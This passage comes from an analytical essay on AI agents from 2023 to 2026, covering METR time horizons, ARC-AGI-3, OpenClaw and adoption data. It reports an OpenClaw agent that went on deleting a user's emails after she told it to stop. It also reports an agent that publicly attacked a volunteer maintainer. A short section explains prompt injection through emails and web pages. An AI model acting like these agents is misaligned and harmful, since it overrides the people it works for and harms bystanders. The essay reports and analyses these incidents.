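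That date doesn't quite fit the explanation, since o1 came out in September. A reader of the post thought the pattern was clearer in the horizons at 80% success. In this reader's view, they stagnated after GPT-4, rose rapidly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, then grew at the earlier rate again after o3, from a higher starting point.

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, was less impressed. He had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring time horizons of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Progress had sped up but had not made a very large jump, even though developers had increased both reinforcement learning and the size of their training runs.

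*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of developers' computing budgets and they could no longer multiply it cheaply. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November shows no such slowdown yet. Either developers still had room to scale up reinforcement learning, or something else had become the main driver of progress, possibly AI's growing role in AI research.

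The timing makes it likely that training to act was a major cause, but doesn't show how much it contributed. Pretraining also improved over the same years, and as the arithmetic of the eight attempts shows, each improvement in pretraining makes more tasks available to practise on. Developers could settle the question by training one copy of a pretrained model to act, leaving another as a chat model, and putting both in the same loop. They have surely run this experiment internally.

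### Where the setup still counts

METR's figures measure a model and its scaffold together. Before each evaluation, METR's staff try the model on a small practice set, choose a suitable scaffold from several and fix failures unrelated to ability, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This preparation implies that the choice of scaffold affects the results.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the setup can matter for a very strong model. The ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules by trying things. Frontier models scored under 1% at launch. In September, OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra (Willison, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one,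 according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted.

The same model missed almost a third of the available points with the standard setup and none with the adapted one, so the lower score alone would considerably underrate it. But eight months earlier, models using the standard setup had scored under 1%, so newer models account for about 70 points of the gain and the adapted setup for the remaining 30. The adapted setup also depended on having a model that could benefit from it.

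Developers increasingly change the model and its scaffold at the same time. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it also updated Codex, its scaffold for coding agents, to operate a computer faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that tasks finished 1.9 times as fast as with GPT-5.6 Sol, but this figure combines both changes, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. A model trained inside its developer's own scaffold also learns to work with that scaffold, which may be part of why the adapted setup helped so much on ARC-AGI-3.

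Even the strongest model also depends on being able to write things down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on questions it had to answer without written reasoning, and put its time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The tasks differ from METR's, so the numbers are only loosely comparable. Still, a model that can do perhaps half an hour's worth of thinking without writing and a week's worth of work in a loop gains a great deal from being able to take notes, run things and look at the results.

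Users also supply part of the setup. *45 Thoughts About Agents* recommends having one agent do the work and another check it, because agents focus so heavily on the main goal that they neglect other requirements. It also gives a first-hand example of a coding job that would have taken a day or more by hand. After half an hour spent writing a detailed prompt, the agent got everything right on the first attempt. The essay treats AI's impact as the result of multiplying eight factors, including pretraining, later training, scaffolding and the user's skill. If that is roughly right, no factor accounts for a fixed share of the impact, because the effect of each depends on the others. A scaffold that doubles what a model can do adds very little when the model can do almost nothing, as was the case for much of 2023.

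### Work that no program can check

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with precise instructions and automatic scoring. METR warns that the people who do its tasks lack the background knowledge a regular employee has, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for a regular employee. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running tests on it.

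In the November update, METR had models design new evaluations for its own researchers, and Newsroom America reports that the staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Claude Opus 5.5's designs were graded "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal, while those of every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

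The largest reported gap concerns work inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that Google and OpenAI had published about tasks their own employees gave to agents. At 80% success, the horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for models of the same general ability were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, or between six and nine hours.

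Some of that gap may come from the 80% threshold. Naam's essay discusses the objection that some of the assigned tasks were impossible. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than one in five is impossible, even a perfect agent can't reach 80% at any task length. Employees also tend to assign tasks they think an agent might just manage, which are harder than those on a fixed list. The six-to-nine-hour figure was also extrapolated from other benchmarks rather than measured by METR.

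Accounting for those objections could shrink the 33-fold gap, but probably would not close it. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. In late 2026, agents can generally do long jobs when somebody has defined success precisely, but can reliably do only much shorter ones when nobody has. People get useful work from them in both cases. *45 Thoughts About Agents* dates the change for programmers to the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, after which its author could build software without looking at the code.

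### Ruthenis's bear case

In 2025, before these results, the AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis published *A Bear Case*, a sceptical LessWrong post that drew a specific conclusion from GPT-4's failure. It argues that a language model is competent only at scattered problems, those whose solutions appeared in its training data and those immediately around them. A person who can do one task can do a very similar one, but a model may not be able to, which would explain why agents were so unreliable.

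In the discussion below the post, Ruthenis defended the view by comparing agency with step-by-step reasoning, which had shown promise almost as soon as somebody added "let's think step by step" to a prompt. Nobody had found a comparable phrase for agency. Telling an agent to be madly obsessed with its goal, for example, wasn't known to improve its score. Ruthenis argued that if models were learning agency from text, some version of GPT should have shown it when prompted. Given the large jump from GPT-3, GPT-4 should have been that version, but it wasn't. Ruthenis left about a 20% chance that the ability was there and the next simple trick would bring it out.

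A reader replied that prompting had never really brought out long reasoning either. A prompted model writes a few steps, but it doesn't explore possibilities for tens of thousands of words, abandon dead ends and avoid similar ones later. That behavior appeared only after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Once one model had it, other developers could bring it out in a different model with only about a thousand worked examples. The reader reasoned that so little training could hardly have created the ability from scratch, and that most of what it needed must already have been in the model, out of reach of any prompt. By the same reasoning, the failure of prompts to produce agency was poor evidence that the ability was missing.

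The reader's account has held up better. Training on checkable tasks improved models' performance on long jobs, as it had on long reasoning, and the horizon went from under two hours to about a work week in the year and a half after the post. ARC-AGI-3 is hard to reconcile with the idea of scattered points, since its designers deliberately made the environments unfamiliar. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who called the model's ability to handle novel environments a meaningful step change.

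Some of what Ruthenis described is still visible. Agents are much better at tasks where training could check the answer, and METR's judgment tasks and the companies' internal figures show that they are still uneven. Someone who used "agency" to mean an originality that no checklist captures can still say that it hasn't appeared. But Ruthenis was right that GPT-4 lacked practical agency and, on the evidence of 2026, wrong to infer that practical agency probably wasn't coming.

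### Was it easy, then?

For anyone working with GPT-4 in 2023, the ease claim was false. *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an enthusiastic newsletter essay from that April, pointed out that neither AutoGPT nor BabyAGI involved training models, and presented this as the exciting part because existing models seemed to be enough. But those models lacked an ability that took about two more years to develop, through a kind of training that only a few well-funded companies could do on models of that size.

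Boaz Barak's picture of a thin adapter on a huge predictor also looks dated, because by early 2026 people were discussing when reinforcement learning would take up a sizable part of the computing budget. He was right that most of an agent's knowledge would come from prediction, but turning that knowledge into useful action has taken a substantial industrial effort of its own.

Yet once a company has trained a model to act, the last step is as small as Jaan Tallinn said. A hundred lines of code turn a 2026 model into an agent that fixes most of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The work moved from the scaffold into the model, where everyone who rents the model gets it for the price of a call. The claim that it is easy to turn a model into an agent is therefore true for a hobbyist who starts from a model that someone else has trained to act, but false for the whole path from GPT-4 to a useful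 agent.

This evidence supports Gwern's argument about learning. It also supports the caveat about learning anything complex from scratch, since developers applied reinforcement learning only to models that had already learned a great deal from text.

But the same training also improved AI models used as tools. A model trained to check its work gives better answers in a chat window, where it takes no actions that need approval, and GPT-6 Astra is available to ChatGPT subscribers as well as agent developers. The results therefore support Gwern's argument about learning, but not the separate economic argument for letting agents act unsupervised.

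The sceptics of 2023 were also largely right about GPT-4 when they said that wrapping couldn't supply what it lacked. But what it lacked could be trained, and Mowshowitz had been right that money would keep people looking for it. Because the models improved largely by acquiring what was missing, it is hard to say whether "wrapping will work once models improve" or "wrapping can't supply what is missing" was the better prediction.

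## Home-built agents in 2026, when the models were stronger

In November 2025, another hobbyist, the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, wrapped other companies' models in a program that could act by itself, but by then the companies had trained their models to act. Steinberger had already spent 13 years on his own company. He recalls on the program's website that it began as a weekend project called "WhatsApp Relay". He later named it Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude, renamed it Moltbot after Anthropic's lawyers objected, and settled on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026.

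By then OpenClaw had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, about two months after its first code appeared. AutoGPT had reached that number in about three weeks, but it levelled off after roughly 150,000. In *OpenClaw Just Passed React*, Griffiths counted 247,191 stars for OpenClaw on 2 March 2026. React, a library that many large websites use, had collected slightly fewer in 13 years. Griffiths points out that GitHub has far more users than it once did.

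Purchases are better evidence of use than stars because they cost money. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who bought a Mac mini to experiment with such programs and heard from the shop's staff that the machines were selling fast. Some newspapers also credited OpenClaw with a jump in the shares of Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers, though the company's chief executive had also just bought shares.

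In February, Steinberger announced on his site, steipete, that he was joining OpenAI to build an agent that "even my mum can use". He said OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation.

### A program that doesn't wait for a message

OpenClaw runs continuously on the user's own computer or a rented server. The user writes to it from WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat app, and it passes the message to a model such as Claude or GPT. It can do things such as edit files, run commands and operate a web browser. Many users also give it standing access to their email and calendars.

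OpenClaw also acts when nobody has written to it. Its documentation page *Heartbeat* describes a timer that prompts the model every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic accounts. The user can keep a short checklist for the model to go through each time. The developers have since turned this timer into an ordinary scheduled job. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a new installation starts with one such job, and the model can return a marker meaning there is nothing to report.

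OpenClaw prompts its model on a timer, and at 30-minute intervals the model gets 48 prompts a day that no person wrote. One sceptic argued in 2023 that language models lack agency because they react and then go silent. The models behind OpenClaw still stop after each response, but the timer prompts them again. An unexpected message from the program is therefore not evidence for the drive claim.

The same goes for much of what happened on Moltbook, a social network for these agents that opened in January 2026. Some observers took the agents' posts as signs of a conspiracy against their makers. Willison thought the agents were playing out science fiction from their training data, and called most of what they posted "complete slop".

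Other programmers soon wrote smaller versions, including nanobot, zeroclaw and picoclaw. Karpathy was most interested in NanoClaw, which by default runs everything in containers, which are sealed-off parts of the computer. Its core is about 4,000 lines of code, few enough for one person to read and check. Nakajima's program had only 140 lines and mini-SWE-agent has a hundred or so, but a basic agent loop doesn't need to connect to chat apps, run on a schedule or protect the rest of the machine. The smaller versions suggest that one programmer could build the whole personal assistant, apart from the model.

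Some of the new scaffolds also fixed old problems, such as BabyAGI's endless to-do list. Hermes Agent, a program similar to OpenClaw, also has a timer, but Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a standing instruction for the agent to reply briefly and stop if nothing important has changed.

### What people got done

| | AutoGPT, spring 2023 | OpenClaw, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
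| Model | GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, trained mainly to answer messages | The user's choice, including Claude and GPT models trained to act |
| Scaffold | Works on one job, started from a terminal | Runs all the time, with chat apps and a timer |
| Permissions | Web searches, files and a few other commands, with approval of each step by default | Often email, calendar, browser and command line |
| What users got done | Song lyrics, short reports, a flawed three-page website | Sorting email, checking in for flights, arranging a dry-cleaning pickup |
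| What went wrong | Repeated steps, invented facts, unfinished jobs | Deleted email, a public attack on a volunteer programmer |

The agent that handled the dry cleaning belonged to Bret Greenstein, the chief AI officer of a consulting firm. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it wrote to the cleaner, agreed on a time by email, watched a doorbell camera to confirm the pickup and then told him it was done. Greenstein's agent could contact somebody, wait for the answer and check what had happened, whereas AutoGPT's model had planned to survey users it had no way of reaching.

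Griffiths mentions a mother who uses OpenClaw through a family WhatsApp group for shopping lists, meal plans and children's activities. These are small jobs, and satisfied users chose the examples. But in April 2023, Mowshowitz noticed that few of AutoGPT's equally excited users had any results to show.

### The deleted inbox

The best-documented failure happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. She had tried OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks. In February 2026 she pointed it at her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so.

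The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the scaffold shortens the earlier conversation to make room in the context window. The shortened version left out Yue's instruction to wait, but the model still had the job of clearing the inbox.

Willison reproduces Yue's screenshot of what followed. The agent announced a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. It carried on, with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini.

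Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. Such a promise helps only if the scaffold saves it and puts it into later prompts, and a failure to carry text forward in this way had caused the deletions.

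Much of the fault lay with the scaffold, as it had with BabyAGI's memory loss. AutoGPT enforced its approval step in code, so its model couldn't act without a keypress, even if it lost every instruction. Yue's approval step was a sentence in the prompt. Her test couldn't reveal this weakness because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

The model was partly at fault, since a careful assistant would hesitate before throwing away most of somebody's mail and would certainly stop when told to. Yue explained how the instruction got lost but not why her later messages had no effect. This agent was competent enough to do a lot of damage in three minutes, whereas a 2023 agent with the same gap in its memory would probably have got stuck somewhere in the mail program.

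Two weeks before Yue's incident, an account that appeared to run on OpenClaw proposed a small change to matplotlib, a free charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, turned the change down. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice. There is a similar contrast here with ChaosGPT, which had managed only two tweets. Willison notes that some readers doubted whether the matplotlib agent acted alone, because an owner could easily have told it to write the post. Its anonymous operator later contacted Shambaugh.

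### Whether people moved from chatting to delegating

AI companies can see how many of their customers chat with a model and how many delegate tasks to it. That data bears on Gwern's claim that agents will displace tools, which stories about OpenClaw can't test.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI products in the first half of 2026: ChatGPT, which is mainly for conversation, and Codex, an agent that people use mostly for programming but also for documents and data.

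| June 2026 | Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People with personal accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with business accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | almost all | 99.8% |

By then, agents wrote most of the text that models produced for businesses, yet about five in six business users hadn't used Codex that month. If nearly everyone in the table also used ChatGPT, the average business Codex user got about ten times as much text from Codex as the average business user got from ChatGPT ((63.3 / 17.3) / (36.7 / 100)). For personal accounts, the ratio is at least 20.

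Token counts exaggerate the change, because an agent writes a lot that nobody reads, such as commands and notes to itself. A few heavy users also account for much of the total. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* puts Codex's share at 99.8% for the company as a whole but a little over 85% for the average employee.

User counts probably understate agent use. About 22% of ChatGPT exchanges involved a tool such as web search, so some people who never opened Codex were using a short agent loop.

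Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that the share of business users who used Codex was barely above zero in August 2025. Even after another fivefold rise, under 5% of people on personal accounts would use Codex if the total number of users stayed the same. The authors include OpenAI employees and paid contractors, and OpenAI sells Codex, but it has little obvious reason to publicise how few individuals use it.

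People who do delegate work to agents hand over larger jobs than before. From January to June, the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. These estimates describe what people asked for and don't show how often the agent succeeded.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that the product affects how people work even when the task is the same. The typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in Anthropic's chat products, while the typical session that did so in Claude Code, its programming agent, contained a single human prompt. A gap in delegation remained when both products ran the same model, so better models alone don't explain it. People who choose Claude Code may like delegating more, and the comparison doesn't show which posts were better.

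People weren't delegating much more in chat. PPC Land, citing an earlier edition of the index, reports that people collaborated with the model in 53% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, compared with 52% in November. Delegation was growing mainly because people used a different product for it, Claude Code, and many kept using it. Anthropic says the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with it.

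The claim that agents displace tools was close to true inside OpenAI by mid-2026, partly true in businesses and false for the general public. Johnston and colleagues argue that if the models' ability were all that mattered, people with access to the same models would use them in similar ways. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use, colleagues who share tricks, and work that suits the product. Gwern's argument relied on competition, which puts more pressure on businesses than on somebody planning a holiday, and the figures fit his argument. But businesses also do more programming, which agents do best, so the pattern has at least two explanations.

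### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, as AutoGPT did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

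Experienced users had evidently stopped checking every step and instead watched the agent and stepped in when needed. Part of the trend may arise because people who disliked handing over work quit long before their 750th session. Even so, the trend resembles the way Karnofsky in 2012 described people gradually dropping reviews much more closely than AutoGPT's continuous mode did.

Most delegation is still brief, with a median turn of 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It grew smoothly across model releases, which led Anthropic to conclude that existing models could handle more independence than people gave them. Anthropic calls this a "deployment overhang". It differs from an agent overhang because the agents already exist and people are limiting their independence.

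The study also covered other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models. In a sample of nearly a million actions, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. Claude made all the classifications, without access to any checks that customers carried out elsewhere.

### Where people still want a tool

People who build agents for companies cite reliability more readily than any other reason. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy per step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. Newer models have become more reliable since he spoke in February 2026, so this reason is also the most likely to fade.

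High stakes keep people involved even when an agent is usually right. Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, described agents that investigate security alerts. A mistake either locks out paying customers or lets an attacker in, so his agents work within tight limits. Another consultant's client wanted to automate messages to investors. The agent wrote them well but couldn't tell when an investor was losing interest, so a person decided what to send. A business may want a person to answer for such decisions however good the agent is. The evidence comes mostly from interviews, though, and none of these studies separates fear of liability from doubt about the agent's judgment.

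Security is harder to fix. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. Steinberger called this "an industry-wide unsolved problem" when he announced OpenClaw's name. Anyone who lets an agent read their email also lets strangers put text into its prompt. AutoGPT had the same weakness when it read web pages, but it usually had access to little worth stealing. In March 2026 the Chinese government restricted OpenClaw at state agencies and banks because of such risks. *45 Thoughts About Agents* describes a direct trade-off in which giving an agent more access and having it ask permission less often makes it both more useful and more dangerous.

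Some of the reluctance remains even when the agent makes no mistakes. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 university students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and were bothered when it went beyond what they would have authorised. The researchers call this "delegation regret" and note that users have no good way to specify in advance what an agent may do. The group was small and already knew AI well. Still, a more capable model wouldn't necessarily help, because it could also be better at doing things the user hadn't authorised.

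People's preferences also matter. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of agents at work and at home. People wanted more automation where they trusted the agent, had used AI for that task before or expected to save money, and less where handing over the task would make their lives less fulfilling. Many were happy for an agent to do most of the work as long as they kept the final say.

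These were answers about imagined situations, but people also held back in an experiment. In *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), one group was told to rely on an AI assistant as much as possible, yet some members rarely or never used it. The group delegated only modestly more than a group that was free to choose. The assistant still saved the first group a lot of clicking, because members occasionally handed it large pieces of work.

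Gwern's caveat about agents that are considerably worse covers reliability and security, but not the preferences of somebody who enjoys choosing the recipe. Economic pressure could push that person's employer to use agents, but it has little effect on how the person cooks at home, so they could keep using tools there however good agents become.

### What differs besides the model

The two waves look like a natural experiment. In both, a programmer outside the big laboratories published a rough program within months of a strong new model, and many enthusiasts tried to hand it their chores. The claim that people will try to turn AI tools into agents held both times. Enthusiasm was similar, but the models were much better in the second wave, and the results improved from almost nothing to useful errands.

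However, other things had changed besides the models, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. OpenClaw began as a weekend project, but within three months about 600 people had made 10,000 changes to it. Users had also spent three years learning how to instruct a language model, many had already worked with coding agents, and they gave the program far more access. These changes reinforced one another. People gave agents access to their email because models had become good enough to do something with it, and that access let the models do more.

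In the earlier calculation with illustrative odds, success in a second attempt with a stronger model counted heavily against the view that wrapping a model can't supply what the model lacks. OpenClaw is close to being that second attempt, but it justifies a smaller shift than the calculation gave, because the evidence for its successes is mostly users' own stories, whereas AutoGPT's failures also showed up in controlled tests.

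OpenClaw lets the user choose the model, so it would make a better experiment possible. The same user could give one installation the same errands twice, first with a model as strong as GPT-4 and then with one from 2026, without changing the scaffold or the permissions.
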